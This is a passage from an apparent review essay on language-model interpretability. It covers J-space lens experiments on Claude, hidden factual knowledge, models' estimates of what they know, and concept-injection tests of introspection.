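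I think this objection is largely right about the line lengths. A defender could say that the question makes the model work out something new, and that may happen in a related experiment. The researchers put one of two questions before the same passage. When they asked Claude to predict the next word, it correctly supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When they asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. Because the question came first, it may have changed how Claude processed the passage, or it may have exposed a classification that Claude would have made anyway. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

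Even so, the experiments show that a tester who monitored only the J-space while the model wrapped lines would find no sign of the length, although the model was using it. Grammatical tense is another example. The researchers removed the J-space part of a probe for tense, and a sentence in the past tense strongly activated what was left, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking.

### Knowing that a passage is in Spanish

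A second experiment shows that a fact can be in the J-space without being in use. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. They asked it to name the language, answer questions that depended on the language, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks.

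The researchers then swapped that name for another across the tokens of the question. With "Spanish" changed to "French", Claude said that a Spanish passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and it gave the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. Yet it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted it. Across the eight passages, the answers that named the language or reasoned from it followed the swap on almost every trial, while results on the other two tasks hardly changed.

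So "Spanish" is in the J-space while Claude continues the passage, but the continuation doesn't depend on it. A partial explanation is that the swap covered the question but not the passage, so Claude could still use the Spanish words themselves to continue the text. The line-length swap covered every position, so this explanation doesn't apply there. But the same unchanged Spanish words were available when Claude named the language, and it still said "French". The two kinds of task must therefore use the information through different routes.

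### Whether the J-space has a special role

Swapping J-lens vectors shows that the model uses them, but it might use other representations of the same concept just as much. To test this, the researchers built concept representations without the lens and split each into a J-space part and the rest.

In the first test, which concerned report, Claude had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. To represent each item, the researchers took the activations just before the model responded to "Tell me about" that item and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the resulting vector's variance. They then swapped the chosen item for another using either the J-space part or the remainder, scaled to the same size, and counted how often the new item was among the model's five most likely answers.

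The second test used 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, like the spider. The researchers represented each intermediate concept by averaging activations over several texts that implied it through different clues, then subtracting the average for all the intermediate concepts. This time the J-space part made up roughly 10–15% of the variance. A swap succeeded if the model's top answer changed to the one that fitted the new concept.

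| What the researchers swapped | Report | Two-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the other representation | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of that representation | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For the model's reports, the large contrast between 59% and 5% is not very surprising, because Gurnee and colleagues chose the J-lens vectors for their effect on what the model says. The fall to zero is even less surprising, since a model can hardly say "rugby" if the researchers keep the directions that lead to "rugby" from getting any stronger.

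The results on reasoning are harder to explain that way. In the spider example, holding "spider" and "ant" fixed doesn't stop the model from saying 6. The rest of the representation had a substantial effect (28%), but most of it vanished when the researchers held the J-space coordinates of the intermediate concept fixed. The rest of the representation seems to have worked mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. This suggests that the next step of the reasoning takes its input from the J-space.

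Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps of intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swaps of answers, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer. It is also evidence against another explanation, that the vector for "spider" contains some of the vector for 8, so that the swap changes the answer directly.

### One concept, many tasks

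Access also requires a system to be able to apply a fact to different tasks. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", the same edit changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent to fit China. Swaps worked less well for other concepts. At normal strength, the new answer came first in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with number words. Across all 192 trials, which also covered months and animals, it came first in 76, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

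Part of the case for broad availability comes from the model's weights. In the middle layers, MLPs amplify J-lens vectors roughly ten times as much as random directions. A small set of attention heads specialises in copying J-space contents between positions. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), in some parts of the network about a hundred times as many components read from or write to J-space patterns as ordinary ones. A programmer would use this sort of wiring to give many routines access to D.

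### What the model can do without its J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also tried removing the J-space's main contents. They deleted the ten most active J-lens vectors from the stream at every position across a band of layers. They spared any token that was among the model's ten most likely next tokens in a normal run, so that the deletion would not simply prevent the model from giving its answer. The heaviest version covered the widest band of layers.

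Claude then scored close to zero on two-step questions, but it wrote fluently and still did well at:

- multiple-choice exams,
- finding answers in a given text,
- judging whether a review is positive, and
- recognising ungrammatical sentences.

The model performed much worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with its J-space intact, on analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets, a simple cipher and trivia questions. Its performance on mathematical word problems dropped much less if it could write out its working. The written steps can replace intermediate results that it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

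Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that survive as more automatic, but this description fits some results better than others. Translation suffers, though it seems as practised as anything a language model does. A multiple-choice exam and a trivia quiz both test factual recall, yet only the trivia score collapses, perhaps because the exam lists the right answer among the options and the model only has to pick it. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

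In another experiment, the model read a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to name either the country described or a different one. Deleting "France" from the early part of the J-space barely affected how well the model named the country described, but made it fail about five times as often when it had to name a different one. A model can therefore answer correctly without having the fact in the form it needs to control its answer. Similarly, Block's blindsight patients guess correctly but can't reason from what they guess.

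### What the lens can miss

All these results depend on the lens, which can identify only concepts that have their own token. "Photosynthesis" takes several tokens, so the lens shows just the fragment "phot". A concept without a short name might not show up at all. Butlin and his co-authors distinguish the J-space from a hypothetical "W-space" that contains everything the model can actually report and reason from. The W-space might have one representation for a dog that acts and another for a dog that is acted on, while the J-space has separate vectors for "dog", "Dog" and "DOG". A fact that the lens doesn't show may still be in the W-space.

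This matters most for the line lengths, because number words behaved oddly in the swaps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the workspace, or that its working representation of a number may not align with the vector for the number's name. In the second case, the count could have been in the W-space the whole time Claude was wrapping lines. Swapping the number vectors changed the stated length from 46 to 65, but that shows only how the model represents the length when someone asks for it. A better test would find the representation the model uses for wrapping lines, divide it as in the two-step experiment, and see whether altering the part outside the J-space can change a stated length while the J-space coordinates stay fixed.

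The middle band of layers doesn't seem to be an artefact of the lens. The researchers fed the model blends of two country names and measured, without the lens, how close the activations were to each country. In the early layers the activations reflected the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the model they settled sharply on one country or the other.

Anthropic has released its code and an interactive demonstration for open models, and independent checks have begun. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who contributed to the same set of commentaries, reproduced some of the findings on one open model. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers. Given the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24. A simpler method, which feeds each layer's stream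 directly into the model's final scoring step, showed "spider" only after layer 26. This confirms that the lens can find unspoken concepts in a model other than Claude, but it doesn't show that the model reasons with them.

### Adding one way and explaining another

The model can report the line length when asked, so a fact it could not report even then would be stronger evidence of a gap between computing and access. Arithmetic may provide an example. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimates the size of the sum, another works out that the last digit must be 5, and together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding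 the tens.

Dehaene and Naccache compare the model's explanation with people's habit of inventing explanations for what they do. The model has presumably read many descriptions of the school method and none of the method it used. It may have just given the usual answer to a common question, so its explanation is weak evidence that it tried to report its own method and failed. Still, asking for an explanation didn't reveal the method the model had used.

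The failure is also limited, because the results of the separate steps can be in the J-space even if the way the model carries out each step is not. For example, when Claude Opus 4.5, another Anthropic model, worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. The vault's planner is similarly limited when it can read D but has no information about how the scale works.

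### Right answers that the model never gives

Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs*, looked for facts that models hold but don't express. They had three open models answer factual questions from memory and collected 1,000 answers to each question. They scored the answers in two ways. The *external* scores used only the models' outputs, such as the probability of producing an answer or of judging it true. The *internal* score came from a probe they trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations.

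The study measured knowledge of a fact by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and calculating the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. For example, two correct wordings and five wrong answers make ten pairs. If the external score ranks five pairs correctly and the internal score ranks seven, the model has 0.5 external knowledge and 0.7 internal knowledge. The internal figure is then 40% higher than the external one, which was also the average gap in the study.

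In some cases the internal score ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. If a model had even a 0.3% chance of giving an answer on each attempt, the answer would be missing from all 1,000 only about one time in twenty. Asking repeatedly is therefore not a practical way to retrieve these facts.

This comes closer than the line lengths to a fact that the model can't access, since the probe identifies the right answer better than repeated questions or the model's own judgments of the answers do. But the probe works only if the model is given the right answer to read. It detects a difference in activations between reading the right answer and reading a wrong one, which is a form of recognition, much as a person who can't remember an author's name may still recognise it in a list.

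The bigger doubt is whether the model computes the fact at all, because it may never use the information the probe detects. Researchers could test this by removing that information and checking whether the model gets worse at anything besides answering the original question.

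## Do language models know which facts they hold?

It takes a probe and a thousand attempts to find an answer that a model holds but never gives. Users more often see a model confidently answer a question when it doesn't hold the answer. To avoid this, the model needs a signal for whether it holds the fact, like register K in the vault program, and that signal must be able to affect whether it answers.

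### "Is this true?" and "Do I know this?"

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) defined two estimates that researchers still use. The Anthropic models in the study, which had up to 52 billion weights, are now old.

To get the first estimate, the researchers had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. *P(True)* is the probability the model gives to (A). Without examples of the task, the estimates mostly stayed close to 50%. They improved when the prompt included worked examples, and on short-answer questions they improved again when the prompt also included five of the model's own attempts. With this help, the answers the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

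P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. Kadavath and colleagues point out that this is a judgment about the world. Judging whether George Washington was the first president is the same task whoever proposed the answer, and a model usually can't tell its own text from someone else's. Accurate P(True) scores therefore show that a model has access to facts, but they are little evidence of whether it represents that it holds those facts.

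The second estimate, *P(IK)*, for "I know", comes closer to K. It is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before anyone proposes an answer. Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If it was right 20 times and wrong 10 times, they added the question to the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They gave the network an extra output for P(IK) and trained the whole network on these labels.

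They scored the result by its AUROC, the chance that P(IK) is higher for a random question the model can answer than for a random one it can't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| New questions about… | Trained on trivia only | Trained on everything except word problems |
|---|---|---|
| trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
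| writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| mathematical word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The skill carried over only partly to new tasks, where the probabilities were often too low. P(IK) did respond to information in the prompt. The largest model's P(IK) for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013 rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about Idaho's hall of fame before the question.

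P(IK) can also be high when there is no fact to hold. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, gave the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four.

### Good calibration without self-knowledge

A system is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it gives a confidence of 70%, and likewise for other values. Good calibration doesn't prove that a system knows what it knows, because it may only be judging how hard the questions look.

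Suppose a system answers 100 easy-looking questions and 100 hard-looking ones, and gets 90 of the first and 30 of the second right. If it gives a confidence of 90% for every easy-looking question and 30% for every hard-looking one, its calibration is perfect, but it cannot tell which 10 easy-looking questions it will miss. Its AUROC is also good. There are 120 × 80 = 9,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 90 × 70 = 6,300 of these pairs, and the two are tied in another 3,000, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore 7,800 / 9,600 ≈ 0.81, not far below the 0.86 for trivia. Anyone who had read the questions and seen the system's past results could have assigned the same confidences.

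Researchers can separate the two explanations by giving the same questions to different models. When one model can answer a question and another can't, the question's general difficulty is the same for both. So if a model is more confident on the questions that only it can answer, its confidence must depend on something besides their general difficulty.

Kadavath and colleagues tested two models, A and B, which had the same design but were trained on different collections of text. In the trivia test, there were 650 questions that only A got right and 826 that only B got right.

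| | Only A is right | Only B is right |
|---|---|---|
| A's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model was about 6 points more confident on its own group of questions, whereas difficulty alone would have pushed both models' estimates towards the same group. The gap is small and has another possible explanation. Each model had trained on its own results, so A might have learned that it does well on sport and badly on opera.

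The researchers therefore also trained each model on the other's results. If a model's internal states help, it should learn to predict its own results better than the other model does. A and B predicted A's results equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863, but B predicted its own results better than A did (0.872 versus 0.846).

### Can another model predict it just as well?

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, repeated the comparison with larger models and found that a model had no advantage in predicting its own correctness. They trained Meta's Llama 3 70B to predict from the question alone whether it would get a multiple-choice exam question right, and its predictions were correct 77.6% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, trained to make the same predictions about Llama, was correct 78.2% of the time. When the models could also read the answers, Qwen was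 better than Llama at judging both its own answers and Llama's. Xiao and colleagues attributed this to Qwen knowing more of the right answers.

Xiao and colleagues then trained a much smaller model on the results of eight models. It predicted each model's successes better than a model of the same size trained only on that model's results, by 2.2 percentage points on average. They conclude that estimating confidence is a skill learned from past results, which carries over between models and doesn't depend on introspection.

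Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found a flaw in such comparisons. The models they studied agreed on about 80% of factual questions, meaning both were right or both were wrong. One model can then predict another's correctness quite well just by predicting its own, so averaging over all questions may hide an advantage from self-knowledge.

Researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations from the end of the question, before any answer. Some probes read the model's own activations, and others read a different model's activations for the same question. Overall, the two kinds did about equally well for most models. On questions where the two models' results differed, probes that read the model's own activations did about 5% better for factual recall. This held in all nine combinations of three models and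 three sets of factual questions. There was no advantage for mathematics.

The factual advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth, which is consistent with a signal from memory retrieval. Retrieving the name of a minor composer depends on what a particular model learned, whereas any model can probably detect the difficulty of a mathematics problem from its text.

The 5% gap may overstate how much a model's own activations add. A probe on another model's activations learns to rely on signs that the other model will succeed, because the two models usually succeed on the same questions. Those signs mislead the probe on questions where only one model succeeds. The gap is still evidence of signals specific to one model, because the probe could be misled this way only if the other model's activations carried such signals.

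A signal from retrieval also can't show that a retrieved "fact" is false. According to research by Chi and colleagues that Ashuach and colleagues review, a model's internal states are indistinguishable whether it retrieves a false "fact" or a true one. K can't detect the lead copy on the scale for the same reason.

### Features for known and unknown names

A probe finds only what researchers trained it to find, and the model may not use that information. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal that the model does use. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 2 models and with sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained to break the models' activations into features.

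They first asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each feature, they then looked at the last token of every name and calculated

score = share of unknown names where the feature is active − share of known names where it is active

A feature that was active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for known names. To find features that don't depend on the type of name, Ferrando and colleagues ranked them by their lowest score across the four types. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

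The researchers added these features to the residual stream while the chat version of the model answered 100 questions about unknown names. The model already refused some of these questions. With the "unknown" feature added, the smallest Gemma refused nearly all 100, as well as a question about a famous player. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the weights so that no part of the network could write the "unknown" feature, and fell slightly when they added the "known" feature. The model had declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when the "known" feature was added.

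The interventions were strong, with additions about twice the size of the stream, but the researchers compared them with equally large additions of random features. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma and in a Llama model. The autoencoders had learned the features from a version of the model that had not yet been trained as a chat assistant, so chat training seems to have put an existing signal to a new use.

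Unlike K, the "unknown" feature also affects how the model retrieves facts. Certain attention heads fetch facts about a name and carry them to the position where the model will answer. Adding the feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when it was famous. It is as if setting K to 0 also weakened the connection to D. Intervening on this feature therefore changes both the model's access to the facts and any record of having them, and either change could cause a refusal.

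Ferrando and colleagues tested more directly whether a model knows which facts it holds. They asked it questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?" for many names. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Adding the "known" feature moved it a little further towards "yes", and adding the "unknown" feature to known names moved it towards "no". The features therefore had a slight influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge.

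Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature that was more active just before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it responds to sentences such as one reporting that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. Because the same feature responds to the investigators' ignorance and the model's own, its activity alone doesn't represent the *model* as lacking a fact.

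### A familiar name and a missing fact

Lindsey and colleagues, in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model acts as an assistant, features that represent being unable to answer are active by default. Features for particular famous people and things inhibit these and activate features that represent knowing the answer. The researchers could make the model act as if it had information it lacked, or lacked information it had, by intervening on the known-answer and unknown-answer features.

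The mechanism also misfires without any intervention. In one case, the model tried to name a paper by a particular author and got it wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence that the familiarity of the author's name had switched off the default, although the model couldn't recall a paper by that author. Suppose the vault program set K to 1 whenever it recognised the make of the scale. K would usually be right, because scales of a familiar make usually send a reading, but it would stay at 1 after a thief cut the cable.

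If the known-answer features represent anything about the model's knowledge, the model represented itself as holding a fact that it lacked. One could object that the model was not mistaken about itself, because the name really was familiar and familiarity is not knowledge of any paper. That is a fair description of the features for the name, but it fits the known-answer features less well, because they control whether the model tries to answer and were active here when it had no answer to give.

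It is less certain whether language models know which facts they hold. Lindsey and colleagues can't tell whether the mechanism reflects a deeper awareness or a plausible guess, based on the names in the question, about what the model is likely to know. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes the mechanism to show that a model can answer questions about its own knowledge without introspecting on its activations.

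Researchers could distinguish a signal of familiarity from a record of which facts a model holds by training the model on text about two invented players. Many passages would mention the first player without giving any facts about him, and a single passage would give the second player's birthplace, team and height. A signal of familiarity should respond more to the first player, and a record of facts should respond more to the second. The model would also have to get the second player's details right, since otherwise it would have no facts to record.

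### Answering or delegating

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested larger models with a method borrowed from research on animals, which can show that they are uncertain by skipping a trial. He did not ask the models how confident they were, because a model trained on human writing can produce convincing remarks about its own mind from memory.

Ackerman tested 17 models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 from August 2025. Each model first answered 447 difficult science questions and 500 obscure factual ones, in both multiple-choice and short-answer form. It then played the *Delegate Game*, in which it could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, and the goal was to maximize the team's correct answers. In the version presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference (Ackerman, 2026), the game opens with 50 practice questions that let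 the model judge how good its teammate is.

A model that can tell which questions it will get right should answer those and delegate the rest, but a model that judges only how hard a question looks might do the same. Ackerman therefore used partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after accounting for other factors. He controlled for each question's subject, length, proportion of non-letter characters and, for the science questions, human difficulty ratings. For models whose probabilities are available, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

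Many models still kept the questions they had got right earlier more often than chance would explain. The highest correlation between keeping a question and having got it right was 0.3, where 1 would be perfect, and few models showed the effect on all four sets of questions. But correctness is a rough measure of confidence, since a model can be confident and wrong. For multiple-choice questions, Ackerman instead measured how evenly the model spread its probability over the options. The correlation between this measure and the model's choices about which questions to keep reached almost 0.5 in the best model.

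The models also relied on misleading cues. Several delegated more when a factual question asked for a number, although they did better than average on those questions. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation were misleading. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones.

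A model might delegate whenever no possible answer is strong enough to outweigh the option of delegating, without representing its confidence. Ackerman ran a version in which models give only their decision and no answer, and models could still succeed at it. They might have started looking for the answer before deciding, in which case they would be making a self-attribution on demand, without a standing record of what they know.

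Ackerman's controls can't remove every outward sign of a question's difficulty. His models did as well on reasoning questions as on factual ones, whereas Ashuach and colleagues found model-specific signals only for facts. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the contrast suggests that some of Ackerman's effect on reasoning comes from signs that another model could detect just as well. Researchers could test this by having a second model predict the first one's decisions and successes. Newer models did better in Ackerman's study, so its results may understate what current models can do.

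*AwarenessBench* (2026) includes a more direct test. The model answers a question and then, in a separate turn, reports whether it was able to answer correctly (yes or no). Separating the turns is meant to keep the first answer from influencing the second. But if the first answer is still in the conversation, the model can check it against what it knows, and the test then measures much the same thing as P(True).

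### Anticipating its own answer

Ackerman's *Second Chance Game* tests whether a model can anticipate what it will answer, not just whether it will be right. It gives the model a question from the earlier test, tells it that its earlier answer was wrong without showing that answer, and asks for a different one. To avoid repeating the earlier answer, the model has to work out what it would have said.

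Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt is different. Ackerman measured this by telling them instead that their response had been lost in transmission, and scored each model by

(changes in the game − changes after the neutral message) / (100% − changes after the neutral message)

A model that changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 60% in the game scores 40/80 = 0.5. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

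Some models may have managed this without anticipating anything. Nearly all did better than chance on the questions they had originally got wrong, which they would not have done by choosing at random. GPT-4.1 also does not seem to have picked implausible options, since that would have meant avoiding its earlier second choice. In an interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, it moved to its second choice in 57% of its changes on the science questions and 71% on the factual ones, compared with 33% expected by chance. Some models may instead have made their choices noisier, and several did spread their probability more widely in the game. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all from OpenAI, passed every check on both sets of questions.

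Those checks leave one explanation open. When told that an answer was wrong, a model might infer that the most tempting option is wrong, whoever chose it, and pick the next most plausible one without representing anything about itself. It would then switch more often when two options seemed almost equally good, which fits the finding that the models switched more often when they had been uncertain. A control would be to tell the model that *someone else* had answered wrongly. If it abandoned its own earlier answer just as often, the game would be measuring its view of the options. If it did so more often when the mistake was supposedly its own, that would be better evidence that it anticipates what it would say.

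## Do language models observe their own internal states?

When a language model says that it is unsure, or that it was thinking about bread, the words could come from a meta-representation, as the vault program's answers about its readings come from K. They could also come from cues in the question, training text about minds, or a general signal that something is unusual. Researchers disagree about which of these explains models' reports about themselves.

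### Predicting one's own behaviour

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues proposed that a model introspects if it predicts features of its own answers more accurately than a different model given the same prompt. One such feature might be whether the model's answer to a riddle would start with a vowel. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour, and these models did better than other models trained on records of that behaviour.

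This suggests that a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack. But as Binder and colleagues noted, a model could succeed by silently working out its answer to the riddle and then checking the first letter. Similarly, the shared version of the vault program, which has no K, could read D and predict that it will answer "yes" to a question about the diamond.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) discusses a stricter test that Siyuan Song and colleagues proposed in 2025. A model passes only if its reports about itself are more reliable than any process an outsider could run with the same amount of computation or less. Suppose a model correctly says that its settings make its word choice very random. If a second model can tell this equally well by reading the same text, the first model's report is not evidence of introspection. Song and colleagues showed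 that some apparent successes fail this test.

### Four criteria for introspective awareness

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried to get closer to the mechanism by changing a model's activations and asking the model about them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, he requires a model's description of its internal state to meet four criteria:

- *Accuracy*: the description is correct. The vault program fails this when a power cut resets K and it denies having a reading.
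- *Grounding*: the description depends causally on the state it describes. A model may correctly say that it is a transformer only because its training taught it to say so.
- *Internality*: this causal influence doesn't pass through the model's own output. A model that writes three sentences about bread and then remarks that it seems obsessed with bread may have learned this by reading what it wrote.
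- *Metacognitive representation*: the description comes from a representation of the state itself, not from a direct translation of the state into words.

Lindsey explains the last criterion with a thought experiment. Researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love". The model begins with "I am thinking about", an ordinary way to start an answer, and the stimulation then makes "love" the next word. The sentence is true, but nothing in the model registered the thought before the word came out.

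This criterion is close to the definition of a self-attributed fact. Lindsey says he didn't demonstrate it directly. He looked for indirect evidence by asking questions that a model can't answer just by outputting the word it is biased toward.

### Injecting a thought

To represent a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its "mind", and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials he left the activations alone. On others he added the vector *v* to the residual stream at one layer, while the model read the question and answered it:

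*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

where α is the strength of the injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model said that it detected a thought before it named the concept, named the right one, and wrote coherently.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, the publicly released Claude models never claimed to detect a thought. Weak injections usually went unnoticed, and strong ones took over the model's answer. After a strong injection of "dust", for example, the model reported seeing a faint speck of dust. In another failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but then added that the ocean was calm, so the concept was affecting its words despite the denial.

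Injecting a "bread" vector predictably makes a model more likely to say "bread", but it is less obvious why it should also make the model more likely to say that it detects a thought. One possible explanation is that injections push a model towards answering "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this by making the same injections while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", and "yes" answers didn't increase. He also considered whether the model claimed to detect a thought only because this gave it an opening to mention bread. When he invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still detected the injections on 18% of 50 trials.

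The first explanation may hold for some other models. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Victor Godet found that injections into Mistral-22B pushed it towards "yes" by similar amounts when he asked about injected thoughts and when he asked if 1 + 1 = 3. But he also found that the model could do better than chance on a detection task without yes-or-no answers.

Lindsey also tested whether models use such information when they aren't asked about injected thoughts. He inserted the out-of-place answer "bread" into a conversation as if Opus 4.1 had written it, and the model then called it an accident. When he also added the "bread" vector to the activations from before that answer, the model accepted the answer as intentional. This suggests that the model checks an answer against its earlier activations. However, the vector may only have made "bread" seem to fit the conversation,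 and the model could check for fit without representing an intention.

Gurnee and colleagues found that a model's reports of an injected thought depend on the part of the injected vector that lies in the J-space, the small part of the activations that the model also uses to report and reason about other things. This shows that the model can access the thought, but a model could have access to a thought such as "bread" without representing that it has this access.

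The signs of self-monitoring they found appear only after post-training, the stage that turns a text-predicting model into an assistant. Dehaene and Naccache read these signs as preliminary evidence of C2. Lindsey's results fit this pattern, since none of the models he tested before post-training named injected concepts more often than they raised false alarms. But post-training also changes what a model tends to say about itself, so the self-monitoring might have existed earlier without showing up in its answers.

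### Labels that a model can guess from the text

Singh and colleagues think a test can show introspection in a strong sense only if two conditions hold. The first is *privileged access*, which requires the report to depend on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. The second is *second-order computation*, which requires the report to come from meta-representations. As an example of access without second-order computation, they describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule's reports could be very reliable even if nothing in it represents the activations *as* the system's own states.

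They first examined an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, which seemed to show models reading their own activations. It works as follows:

1. A model reads short sentences about things people have done, some of them wrong, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried".
2. Researchers train a probe to detect wrongdoing from the activations, and divide the sentences into two groups according to the probe's reading.
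3. In a fresh run, the model sees some sentences labelled with their group and has to label new ones.

The models did well, but the groups largely match whether someone did something wrong, and a model can learn that pattern from the sentences without observing its activations. So Singh and colleagues shuffled the right-and-wrong labels before training the probe. The resulting probe measures an arbitrary direction in the activations, which a model could still report if it had access to that direction. With this probe, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, two open models from Meta, did little better than they would have by always choosing the more common label.

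The original experiment is therefore no longer evidence for introspection, but the failure is weak evidence against introspection. People can report pain, though nobody expects them to report the combined activity of an arbitrary set of neurons.

The second experiment Singh and colleagues examined involved conflicts between a model's knowledge and its prompt, such as a prompt in which the capital of France is Rome instead of Paris. Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly each answer appeared across the model's layers and sorted the measurements into three groups. After seeing 30 examples, the model had to predict which group a measurement belonged to. Singh and colleagues tried to make the same predictions using probes given only the network's initial numerical encodings of two names, before any layer had processed them.

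| Accuracy at predicting the strength of… | Llama 3 70B: known answer | Llama 3 70B: prompt's answer | Gemma 3 27B: known answer | Gemma 3 27B: prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Probe on "France" and "Rome" | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| Probe on "Paris" and "Rome" | 49% | 57% | 55% | 48% |

The probes matched or beat the models without being given the prompt's false claim, so a good score on this task is possible without any access to the model's internal conflict. The probes probably relied on something simple, such as how common each name is. The comparison doesn't show that the models used the same shortcut, because the probes learned from 450 examples.

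### When the prompt plants the thought

Lindsey's experiment meets the condition of privileged access by design, because the text is the same with and without an injection. Singh and colleagues object that "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model that detects only irregularity would get the same score as one that detects the alteration.

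They added a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations unchanged and began the prompt with sentences such as "You are obsessed with sushi". When Google's Gemma 3 27B could choose only between an injection and nothing, it reported an injection on 10.9% of the trials that had one and on none of the trials with neither manipulation, but also on 48.5% of the trials with only the added sentences.

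They then offered the models a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama-3.1-70B gave these answers with one wording of the instructions:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model noticed most of the injections but could barely distinguish them from manipulated prompts. When it reported either kind of interference, it answered "injection" 52% of the time after an injection (40.2 out of 77.8) and 38% of the time after a manipulated prompt (17.3 out of 45.0). The difference is small, and results varied widely between concepts. With another wording, the model performed close to chance and mostly answered "injection". Qwen-3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, also failed to distinguish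 the two and mostly answered "nothing".

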